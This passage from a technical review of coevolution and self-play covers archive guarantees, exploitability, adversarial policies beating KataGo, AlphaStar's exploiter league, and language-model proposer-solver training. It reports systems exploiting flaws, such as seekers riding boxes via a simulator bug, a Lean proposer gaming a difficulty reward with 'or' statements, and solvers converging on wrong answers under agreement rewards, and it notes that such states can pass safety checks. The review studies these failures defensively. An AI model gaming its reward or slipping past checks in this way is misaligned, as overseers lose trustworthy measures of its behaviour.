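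De Jong notes that the guarantee for the Nash Memory applies to symmetric games, where learners and tests come from the same set, and requires M to have unlimited size. An equilibrium usually involves fewer strategies than the Pareto-optimal set, which saves space. But a game can have many equilibria, some worse than others for every player.

### No guaranteed speed

None of these guarantees includes a rate of improvement. *A comparison of evaluation methods in coevolution* points out that reaching a desired accuracy may take an infeasible amount of time. An archive can only keep what the search finds. IPCA eventually reaches the true Pareto-optimal set if the number of candidates and tests is finite and the search has some chance of producing each one. That condition is easy to meet, even for a search too slow to be useful. A search that drew 100-bit strings at random would meet it, but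 at a billion strings per second it would take about 40 trillion years on average to find a particular one.

Speed depends on how the search scores its candidates between visits to the archive. The same study compared four scoring methods on a problem with only 512 possible tests. The candidates were rules meant to make a row of nine cells, each 0 or 1, settle on whichever value was in the majority at the start. With all four scoring methods, coevolution using 64 tests at a time beat ordinary evolution using all 512 for the same number of encounters.

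The best method based 70 per cent of each score on the average result and 30 per cent on how well a test distinguished between candidates, or a candidate between tests, with extra credit for distinctions that few others made. The very small p-values reported for these differences overstate the evidence, because each method had only ten runs and the calculation assumes that successive generations are independent observations. In individual runs, the correlation between subjective and objective fitness sometimes became negative, so selection favoured the objectively worse candidates for a few generations.

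### Separating ratings from cycles

How much a designer has to worry about cycling depends on the game. Balduzzi and colleagues give a way to measure this for symmetric zero-sum games, where both players choose from the same strategies. Write A(x, y) for the payoff to x against y, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Then

A(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + C(x, y),

where r(x), the rating of x, is its average payoff against all strategies. The difference in ratings accounts for the part of the result that comes from general strength. The remainder, C, averages zero for every strategy and contains the cycles.

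Take rock, paper, scissors and add a strategy D that loses to all three.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | D | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.75 |

Rock's rating exceeds D's by 0.25 − (−0.75) = 1, which is the amount rock wins against D. The same holds for paper and scissors, so the ratings explain every result that involves D. Rock, paper and scissors have equal ratings, which predict only draws among them. Subtracting the rating differences from the results leaves the original cycle, with a zero for every contest against D.

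A training run that starts at D would first make progress and then cycle. An engineer who measured progress by playing each new champion against D would see every champion win, and so could not tell when progress had stopped.

These ratings are plain averages, so they shift when copies of a strategy are added to the table. With a second copy of rock, the ratings become 0.2 for each rock, 0.4 for paper, 0 for scissors and −0.8 for D. The difference between paper and D is now 1.2, although paper still beats D by only 1, so the ratings now include part of the cycle among rock, paper and scissors.

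*Exploitability* does not have this weakness. It is the amount that the best possible opponent can gain against a given strategy, which in a symmetric zero-sum game is

E(x) = the maximum of A(y, x) over all y.

Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1 because paper always beats it. A player that chooses rock 80 per cent of the time, and paper and scissors 10 per cent each, loses an average of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per game to paper. The equal mixture has an exploitability of 0 because no reply gains anything on average. Exploitability is a natural candidate for a safety requirement because it does not depend on which strategies were in the population during training, or on how many copies of each there were.

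Exploitability is hard to measure in a large game because it requires finding the best opponent. A search gives only a lower bound, set by the best attack it found. Exploitability also doesn't measure ordinary strength. D and rock both have an exploitability of 1, although rock beats D every time.

### Free lunches for champions

Wolpert and Macready, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, prove that some coevolutionary methods perform better than others on average over all possible problems when self-play trains a champion and an opponent then picks the reply that hurts the champion most. This setting is an exception to the pattern in the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which establish that any two search algorithms that never test the same point twice perform equally well on average over all possible problems.

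The smallest example has two moves, two possible replies to each, and payoffs of either 1/2 or 1, which allows 16 games. Suppose training has tried one reply to each move, and move 1 earned 1/2 while move 2 earned 1. The worst result for move 1 must be 1/2. The worst result for move 2 depends on the untested reply, which is equally likely to give 1/2 or 1, so its expected value is 3/4. A champion that plays move 2 therefore does better on average than one that plays move 1, although both had the same training data.

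The usual equality fails because worst results are not spread evenly. Both moves have a worst result of 1/2 in 9 of the 16 games, but both have a worst result of 1 in only one game. An algorithm that takes this into account has an advantage.

The way a search distributes its tests also matters. If the goal is a high worst-case payoff, testing one move thoroughly can give a better result on average than testing ten moves once each. Suppose every move has ten possible replies, payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the search can run ten tests. With no testing, the expected worst-case payoff is 1/11, or 0.091. Testing one reply to each of ten moves and choosing the move with the best result raises it to only 0.100. Testing all ten replies to a single move, and switching to an untested move if the lowest payoff is below 0.091, raises it to 0.123.

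Wolpert and Macready prove that some algorithms perform better on average across all possible games, though they describe these algorithms as superior for all problems. In their simulation, the thorough method did at least as well as the superficial one on fewer than three quarters of the possible games. The average also includes a vast number of games with no structure, unlike the tasks that engineers care about. The more practical result may be that the champion is not guaranteed to avoid the worst possible outcome unless training has tried every reply to at least one move.

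The free lunches depend on choosing a champion for a later contest. Coevolution as biologists study it has no champion, and Wolpert and Macready show that the no-free-lunch result holds again there, under the approximation that populations never return to an earlier state. *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution* (Service and Tauritz, 2008) reorganises the question by solution concept and adds a new example of a free lunch. It leaves open which classes of coevolution have free lunches.

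### Keeping an equilibrium once found

An algorithm without an archive may find the right solution and then lose it. Funes and Pujals prove a result of this kind for a procedure that keeps one player and replaces it with the winner among several mutants. In an intransitive number game confined to a closed region, the player keeps returning to every part of the region, even if one corner holds a player that beats everyone. Few mutations lead to a win near that corner, so the search rarely makes the final move to the unbeatable player.

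Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, study when two evolving populations of λ members each retain an equilibrium. In each generation, the algorithm repeatedly selects a pair, one member from each population, and adds mutated copies of both to the next generation. Let γ be the share of all possible pairs in which both members play the equilibrium. If 80 per cent of each population plays it, γ is 0.64.

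An algorithm is *γ-stable* if populations that start with at least this share almost certainly keep it for a very long time. Formally, there must be a constant δ > 0, independent of λ, such that

P(the share falls to γ or below within e^(δλ) generations) ≤ e^(−δλ).

Larger populations therefore make a loss exponentially less likely. Stability also depends on q, the probability that mutation leaves both members of a pair unchanged. If q is less than γ, no selection method can make the algorithm γ-stable on problems over long bit strings with a single equilibrium and the usual kinds of mutation. Even if selection picked the equilibrium pair every time, mutation would leave only a share q of the copies intact.

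If each string has 100 bits and each bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping, q is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. An algorithm with these settings could not reliably keep even 14 per cent of its pairs at the equilibrium.

Particular selection methods need a larger q. One of them draws two pairs at random and keeps the first if neither of its members would do worse than its counterpart in the second pair against the same opponent. Otherwise it keeps the second. For a game with a single strict equilibrium, where either side loses by deviating alone, Benford and Lehre prove that this method is γ-stable if

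q > 1/(3√γ − 2γ)².

At γ = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 0.80. With strings of 100 bits, the mutation rate would have to be below about 0.115 per cent per bit, roughly a ninth of the rate in the previous example. The bound is exact in that for any lower q there are games where stability fails. At γ = 0.25, the right-hand side reaches 1 and the guarantee disappears, so the theorem does not cover an equilibrium that has only just appeared in the population. Low mutation also slows exploration, so a rate that keeps an equilibrium stable may make it harder to find.

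Benford and Lehre tested two algorithms on three zero-sum games with known equilibria, using populations of 10,000 and 25 runs for each setting. The observed boundary between stable and unstable settings always fell between their theoretical limits. Each run lasted for 400,000 evaluations of the payoff function. The pairwise method compares three payoffs for each selection, so its runs lasted only about 13 generations if all three count as evaluations. The experiment is a good check on where rapid losses begin, but only the proof supports the claim of very long retention.

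The guarantee does not apply to rock, paper, scissors, because a strict equilibrium requires each player to choose a single move and the game's only equilibrium is a mixture of moves. The guarantee therefore largely excludes the games most prone to cycling.

### Harmful equilibria

None of these theorems shows that a solution behaves acceptably. Benford and Lehre note that their formal definition allows any set of strategies to be the solution, meaningful or not. Restricting the definition to Nash equilibria rules out solutions in which one side could gain by changing its strategy alone, but a Nash equilibrium can still be mediocre or harmful.

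Suppose again that only scissors is harmful. The equilibrium strategy plays scissors a third of the time. The Nash Memory would keep scissors in its solution for the rest of the run, since dropping it would count as regress. IPCA would also keep a dangerous learner as long as it passed some combination of tests that no other learner could match.

Forbidding scissors makes a player exploitable if opponents may still use it. The least exploitable mixture of the two harmless moves is rock a third of the time and paper two thirds. Both paper and scissors gain a third of a point per game against it, so its exploitability is 1/3. A search that minimised exploitability alone would exclude every harmless mixture in favour of the equal mixture of all three moves, which includes scissors, the harmful move.

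## Tests of game-playing systems trained by self-play

An experimenter can read a player's strategy directly in rock, paper, scissors, but not in a neural network that plays Go. Outsiders learn about such a network mostly by testing it against opponents. Matches against people show how well it usually plays, while matches against an opponent trained specifically to beat it show how badly it can play.

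KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Before the match, Shin said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Yet a program that plays at a beginner's level had beaten an earlier version of KataGo in almost every game.

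### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go system that learned by self-play. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that explores where the moves lead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

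The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a new network, the *adversary*, in games against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained network would almost always lose to the full program, so training began against an early version of KataGo. As the adversary's win rate rose, it played against later versions and then against KataGo with more search.

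The first successful adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo was using, a player got no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

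Those 1,000 losses show that this adversary's true win rate was very probably below 0.3 per cent, but they provide very little evidence about other opponents. When the researchers repeated the attack on the patched program, the new adversary won all 1,048 games played without search. One winning strategy proves that a program has a weakness, but even after an attack fails, the program may have weaknesses that other attacks would find.

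The second adversary also beat KataGo when KataGo used search, winning 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

Players capture stones in Go by filling every empty point next to them. The adversary first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues think someone who had played for only a few months might see how to save the stones.

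The adversary does badly against ordinary players. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, and a novice on the research team also beat it. This comparison is slightly unfair to the adversary, because it predicted its human opponents' moves with KataGo's network. The researchers doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much.

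People can learn the strategy, though. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Ke Jie, a champion who had lost to AlphaGo, said in an August 2026 livestream that people can beat the strongest programs by playing as if they were stupid. He added that he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this at the time, but this claim is untested.

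### Why self-play had not exposed the weakness

Self-play can correct only the mistakes that lose games. Large rings are rare in normal play, and David Wu, KataGo's developer, estimates that the troublesome kind occurs in fewer than one game in 1,000. Both players are also the same network, so if it rates a doomed ring as safe, it will not try to capture one, and its copy will rarely lose a game that way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues suggest that playing an identical opponent discourages exploration and can leave training in a local equilibrium (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). This resembles the narrow play that Blair and Pollack described, in which skill in one region of a game goes unrewarded because neither player takes the game there.

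Wu also suspected the design of KataGo's network, which passes information between neighbouring points on the board. The network might count a group's empty neighbours by adding them up along the chain of stones, and on a ring it could count the same points again. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. At its strongest, the program played at about the level of top humans but was still vulnerable to ring attacks, so the network's design may contribute but cannot be the whole explanation.

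More search helps but doesn't solve the problem. In eight of ten positions from games against an earlier version of the adversary, 500,000 visits were enough to find a winning move. But when Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five decisive positions against the final adversary, it chose a losing move every time.

The weaknesses also changed during KataGo's training. An adversary that beat the latest version did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against an even earlier one. The team's expert suspected that this early version escaped some attacks by accident, because it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead. Stronger versions made fewer such moves. If the expert is right, KataGo lost some protection by becoming more efficient, and an attack's failure against the early version would have been misleading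 evidence about later ones.

### Training against the attacks

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits. After the researchers trained it further against the newer networks, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

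Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks, which had at least twice as much of this training, and ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they trained the defender until its win rate stopped rising, then trained the adversary against the improved defender. The defender played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest in self-play. The table gives the results of new or further-trained adversaries against each defence, including the vision transformer.

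| Defended program | Attack | Defender's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Ring, by the adversary from the same rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
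| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the *gift* attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier board positions then stops it from recapturing. Wu added examples of this attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, but the May 2024 network still lost more than half its games to another ring attack.

The nine rounds produced no cycling or forgetting of the kind described earlier. Given at least 16 visits, the defenders typically beat the adversaries from all previous rounds, helped by training data that still included games from those rounds. At 256 visits, they would quickly have passed a safety rule that required a defender to win at least 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it had trained on. But the separately trained adversary then won 81 per cent of its games against the final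 defender, after less than 5 per cent as much training computation. In the terms used earlier, the defender had made historical progress without comparable global progress.

The defences made attacks harder. Even after longer training, the separate adversary won only 4 per cent of games when the final defender used 4,096 visits. The ring attack on the December 2023 network also weakened with more search, winning 27 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the research by FAR.AI. An operator who has the compute for a lot of search gets real protection, but none of the defences was as reliable as a human player.

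Wu suggests that the nine rounds covered only a small part of the possible range because rings vary in size, in the stones inside them and in the fights around them, which makes the combinations practically endless. Once an adversary finds one winning combination, its training doesn't push it to find a second. Finding attacks in those rounds took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so faster attack methods might allow training on a much wider range. Tseng and colleagues consider this a possible route to a robust program, but they have not shown that it works.

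### Trained opponents in other games

Self-play can reduce exploitability, the most that any opponent can gain. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports this for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The researchers froze versions of Solly from different stages of training and trained new opponents against each. The opponents earned an average of about 1 point per round against a version trained for 10,000 steps, and less against later versions. As with KataGo, these figures are only lower bounds on exploitability.

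*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an attacker that can remove some of the moves available to a self-play agent. In a family of simplified poker games, choosing which moves to remove was 2.2 times as effective as removing them at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with longer training. This attack breaks the ordinary rules of the game, whereas KataGo's adversary could only place stones or pass. It is therefore more relevant to operators whose systems might lose some of their options in use than to those who expect normal play.

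*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent trained by self-play, without a population of varied opponents, stayed at the top of the public one-against-one ladder in *Generals.io*, an online strategy game, during a two-month trial. That gave regular players some chance to look for weaknesses. But people had used KataGo for years, apparently without discovering the ring attack, before anyone trained an adversary against it.

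### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained partly against opponents designed to find its weaknesses. Its designers trained a *league* of three kinds of agents. The main agents, which produced the final player, trained against themselves and every other agent in the league, including stored earlier versions. *Main exploiters* trained only against current and past main agents. *League exploiters* trained against the whole league to find weaknesses that its members shared.

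*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that main agents are never reset, but a main exploiter is reset each time the league stores a copy of it. The stored copy remains available as an opponent, as in a hall of fame, so the main agent still benefits from keeping its defence against old exploits.

*AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes how the league chooses opponents according to how often they beat the agent. A simplified example shows how this reduces the dilution discussed earlier for archives. Suppose an agent loses 1 per cent of its games against each of 99 stored opponents and 50 per cent against one other. Uniform sampling would select that last opponent 1 per cent of the time, while sampling in proportion to the agent's loss rates would select it 0.5/(0.99 + 0.5), or about a third, of the time. However, this method would never select an opponent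 that the agent always beat, so the league would need to keep checking such opponents to detect forgetting.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar's final player ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players. In a smaller ablation experiment, AlphaStar's designers compared training methods by rating and by the lowest win rate against any past version, which measures forgetting. Plain self-play earned a high rating but led to more forgetting than methods that also used stored opponents, a difference the rating alone would not have shown.

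*TStarBot-X* (2020), a later project, shows how much training time the league takes to reproduce. With the original amount of training, a single period for the exploiters took more than ten days. When the developers shortened that period, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the paper reports that the gap widened as training went on. This is close to disengagement, and an operator could mistake the main agent's winning record for robustness.

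*Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) supports the use of strong opponents with a mathematical result about a game with a series of challenges. One player responds to the challenges, a wrong response swaps the roles, and whoever is responding at the end wins. If a learner makes a mistake with 20 challenges left but would answer all the others correctly, a random opponent can win only by answering all 20 correctly. This happens about once in a million games, so the mistake barely affects the learner's score.

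Benford and Lehre prove that evolution against random opponents needs time exponential in n to find a perfect strategy for this game. One coevolutionary algorithm very probably finds it within a number of games proportional to n² log³ n. Each challenge has two forms, and a single game shows only one of them, so the opponents must also be varied enough to present both. The proof covers one constructed game and does not establish that AlphaStar's league was varied enough for StarCraft. Wang and colleagues think that leagues may be more robust than plain self-play, but AlphaStar's ranking came from online games against people, not from games against a new adversary trained to beat the finished program.

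### How large a population needs to be

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues sort a game's strategies into layers as a way to think about how many opponents are enough. The top layer contains the strategies used in a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. After removing them, an equilibrium of the remaining strategies gives the next layer, and so on. In the earlier example of rock, paper, scissors and a strategy D that loses to all three, the first three form the top layer and D forms the second.

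If a training population contains a complete layer, any new strategy that beats every member must belong to a higher layer. Otherwise it would have been available when that layer's equilibrium was calculated, and no available strategy can beat the equilibrium. For example, paper can beat a population of rock alone without being a better strategy, but only a strategy from a higher layer can beat all three of rock, paper and scissors. The population must therefore be large enough to hold a whole layer, and training must require a new strategy to beat every member.

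The measurements suggested that real games are shaped like a spinning top, with small layers among the weakest strategies, large ones at middling strength and small ones again near the top. If so, a population large enough to cover the largest layers can get past most of the cycles. But the researchers had to estimate the shape of large games from samples of players, and a sample of conventional players is unlikely to include one as strange as KataGo's adversary.

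Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against the idea that skilled play in Go is mostly transitive. For example, suppose KataGo always beats a novice, the novice always beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo 97 per cent of the time. At equilibrium, KataGo and the adversary each have a weight of 34 per cent and the novice has 32 per cent, so all three fall in the same layer. Games between strong conventional players may still be largely transitive, which would help an engineer build a better player but would not show that no weak, peculiar opponent can beat it.

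### Exploits that appear late

In 2019, OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) cites this as an example of an artificial arms race, in which each side developed new strategies in turn. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place. The seekers then used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and moved the box across the floor while standing on it, until they could drop into the shelter.

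The seekers could ride on top of a box to reach the hiders because the simulator let an agent holding a box move itself and the box even when its feet were off the ground. The flaw had been present from the start, but the seekers had little reason to use it until the hiders' defence stopped ramps from giving them an easy way in. An inspector who tested the seekers before then might have found no sign of the exploit.

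A rule against moving a box while standing on it would have meant the same thing throughout the run, and software could have checked it without using the score. But someone would have had to think of it before the seekers found the exploit. A general check that the simulation obeys ordinary physics would cover more cases but be harder to write.

### Conventions that outsiders do not share

Agents trained by cooperative self-play can fail even when no opponent is looking for a weakness. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together soon settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time, but their choice among the nine is arbitrary.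 Two agents from separate training runs therefore match only one time in nine on average, for an average score of about 0.11.

The same thing happens in Hanabi, a card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own and may give only a few hints. Agents trained together can develop private meanings for the hints, such as using a colour to tell a partner which card to play. Hu and colleagues found that agents scoring close to the maximum of 25 with copies of themselves could score only a few points with partners from separate training runs.

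*Other-play* randomly relabels interchangeable parts of the game for one of the partners during training. In the lever game, this makes it impossible to agree on one of the nine identical levers, so the agents learn to choose the tenth. Agents from separate runs of other-play then score 0.9 together, although either would score nothing with a partner from ordinary self-play. An operator who accepted only agents with a training score of at least 0.95 would reject the other-play agents and approve the self-play agents, which usually fail with partners from other self-play runs.

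## Training experiments with language models that set their own problems

The rules of Go determine who won a game, however strangely the players behave. A language model that trains on problems it has written itself starts without an equivalent way to judge its answers. The training process has to supply the problems and often the correct answers too, so mistakes can enter in more places than they can in a game.

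### The training loop

A round of training usually goes as follows.

1. A *proposer*, which some papers call a challenger or conjecturer, writes a batch of problems.
2. A *solver* writes several answers to each problem.
3. A *verifier* scores the answers. It may be a program that runs code, a proof checker or simply a vote among the answers.
4. Training adjusts the proposer and the solver so that each produces more of whatever scored well.

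The proposer and solver are often one model with two sets of instructions. Training typically compares each answer's score with the average score for that problem, so the solver learns nothing from a problem if every answer gets the same score.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used Python as the verifier. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out one of these from the others. Python runs the program, so the correct output does not depend on the model's own judgement. If r is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

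0 if r = 0 or r = 1, and 1 − r otherwise.

As with reduced virulence, the aim is to keep the problems within the solver's reach. Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty get the highest reward, but their formula gives it to the hardest tasks that the solver can still solve. When the solver makes eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.875 if one succeeds and 0.5 if four do. The method worked well on coding and mathematics, and the gains grew from 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 points for one with 14 billion.

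R-Zero, another system from 2025, replaces Python with a vote. The solver answers each question several times, and s is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, give the proposer's reward as

1 − 2|s − 1/2|,

which is highest, at 1, when exactly half of the answers agree. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, write it as min(s, 1 − s), which is half as large and ranks questions in the same order. The solver then trains on the most common answer as if it were correct.

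### Full reward for a question with no answer

Suppose the proposer writes, "A train leaves at 3 pm and travels 120 km. When does it arrive?" The question has no correct answer because it gives no speed. Of the solver's ten answers, five are 5 pm, based on an assumed speed of 60 km/h, three are 4.30 pm and two are 4 pm. Half of the answers agree, so the proposer receives the maximum reward, 1 − 2|0.5 − 0.5| = 1.

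The table compares this question with three sound ones. The last column applies Absolute Zero's formula, assuming that a program can check the answers.

| Question | Ten answers | R-Zero reward | Absolute Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, moderately hard | 5 right, 5 different mistakes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sound, with a common trap | 2 right, 5 with the same mistake, 3 others | 1 | 0.8 |
| Sound and easy | 9 right, 1 wrong | 0.2 | 0.1 |
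| No correct answer | 5 agree, 5 do not | 1 | None, since there is no answer to check |

R-Zero's successors typically keep only questions with agreement between 0.3 and 0.8. The train question passes this filter, and the solver then learns to answer 5 pm. If agreement rises to 0.9, the proposer's reward falls to 0.2, the same as for a sound question the solver has mastered. The question with a common trap may be worse, because it has a correct answer and training reinforces a wrong one.

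The example shows that nothing in this reward discourages unanswerable questions, though it doesn't show how often a proposer writes them. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which is about training models to use tools on images, makes a related criticism that the reward captures only how confused the solver is. Versions of the reward are still used. *Video-Zero* (2026) applies it to questions about videos, with ten answers per question and the same filter. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver in its self-evolving system, so the scoring itself can drift.

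### Controlling the data and controlling the reward

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training depends more on which problems enter the training data or on how the answers are scored. Their solver had to predict what a Python program would print. A strict *gate* ran every proposed program twice and admitted it only if it finished and printed the same output both times. With the gate off, any response the software could parse entered the data.

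The solver's reward was either *grounded*, which was 1 for an answer that matched Python's output, or *internal*, which was the share of 16 answers that agreed with the one being scored. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate. Success meant matching Python's output if the proposer's reward was grounded, or matching the output the proposer had given if it was internal.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small artificial language of 15 operators. Its programs always return a single whole number, so their outputs cannot be ambiguous, and the model had not seen the language in its earlier training. They ran seven of the eight possible combinations on each task. Before self-play, the model scored about 0.14 on the Python task and 0.53 on the artificial language.

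| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python accuracy | Artificial language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Internal | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Internal | Internal | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Internal | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Internal | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Internal | Internal | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

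With the gate on, the model learned under every combination of rewards, even when neither reward used the true output. These runs still had an outside check because the gate relied on Python, but this check controlled the data instead of the score.

With the gate off, all four Python runs fell almost to zero. In the artificial language, only the solvers with an internal reward collapsed. Pu and colleagues explain that this language already guarantees clear outputs, as the gate does for Python. The smaller differences in that column, such as 0.58 without the gate and 0.60 with it, are hard to distinguish from noise, because each figure comes from 150 test problems and has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

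The collapse under an internal reward happens because the reward favors the most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose 12 of 16 answers agree on a wrong output and the other four are correct. Each wrong answer earns 0.75 and each correct one earns 0.25, so training makes the wrong output more likely. When all 16 agree, each earns 1, and training can no longer favor one answer over another. In the Python runs, the gap between the average internal reward and true accuracy reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, which means the solver had nearly perfect scores but almost no correct answers. A safety rule that accepted any solver with an agreement score above 0.9 would have accepted this one.

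Solvers with a grounded reward failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimal numbers were displayed, or side effects. The solver could not predict these outputs reliably, so the proposer was rewarded while the solver's score carried little information. This only loosely resembles disengagement, because chance still gives some answers higher scores than others, and training can follow that noise instead of stopping.

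### Why access to the truth can speed up collapse

When the gate was off and the solver's reward was internal, a proposer with access to correct outputs made the collapse faster, though one would expect it to help. Pu and colleagues call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. They attribute it to the grounded proposer writing cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the solver's answers converge more easily. Since the solver's reward does not favour correct answers, they can converge faster on a wrong one.

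The faster collapse was observed, but the explanation for it is less certain because the experiment did not vary the cleanliness of the programs separately. The paradox concerns only the speed of the collapse, since both runs with an internal solver reward and no gate ended near zero on Python. Turning the gate on removed the problem.

This pair can stay in the collapsed state because both models receive the maximum reward there. When all 16 answers agree on the same wrong output, the solver receives a reward of 1. Its true accuracy is 0, so the proposer's reward is 1 − 0 = 1.

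This is a mediocre stable state, and it resembles collusion in that neither side is under pressure to change. It differs from collusion in the meta-game of learning, where the teacher asks easy questions, because this proposer is rewarded when the solver fails. The state is stable because the two rewards use different standards of correctness, and a single wrong answer can earn both.

### A leaking gate

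Pu and colleagues also varied the gate's strictness by admitting each invalid program with probability ε, using internal rewards for both roles. At ε = 0.05, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the outside test of output prediction barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Outside-test accuracy was still 0.651 at ε = 0.20 but fell to 0.004 at ε = 0.40.

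The average score on a broader test of several tasks did not show the collapse. At ε = 0.40 the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, although the ability the run was meant to train had almost disappeared. An operator who monitors safety with one average over many tests could likewise miss the loss of a particular property.

In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked at a rate of 0.05. At step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 under a gate that stayed strict. Oddly, this did much more damage than the same leak from the start. Variation between runs may explain part of the difference, so the exact thresholds are less reliable than the general pattern.

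### Valid problems that do not help

A problem can pass a gate that keeps out broken problems and still be useless. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found this with Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They wanted a 7-billion-parameter model to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible. For each unproved theorem, the proposer wrote a simpler related one, and the solver made eight attempts at both.

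The proposer's basic reward resembled Absolute Zero's. It was 1 − s, where s is the share of successful attempts, except that it was zero for problems the solver never proved and for the easiest 30 per cent of the batch. With only this reward, the proposer eventually wrote long statements that joined many claims with "or". The share of such statements rose above 80 per cent, compared with less than 10 per cent among the target theorems, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long.

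An artificial example is "x² ≥ 0, or x³ + x = 7, or x is a prime number". The whole statement is true if any part is true, so proving x² ≥ 0 is enough. A proposer can make such statements confusing while leaving the solver some chance of success, which is probably why they earned high rewards. Lean checked every proof correctly. The flaw was in the reward for writing problems, which depended on their difficulty and did not depend on what the solver might learn from them.

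This failure doesn't exactly match any of the four older ones. It most resembles a mediocre stable state, since the proposer and solver can both earn rewards on problems that contribute little. But the solver kept improving on the target theorems, so the run as a whole had not settled.

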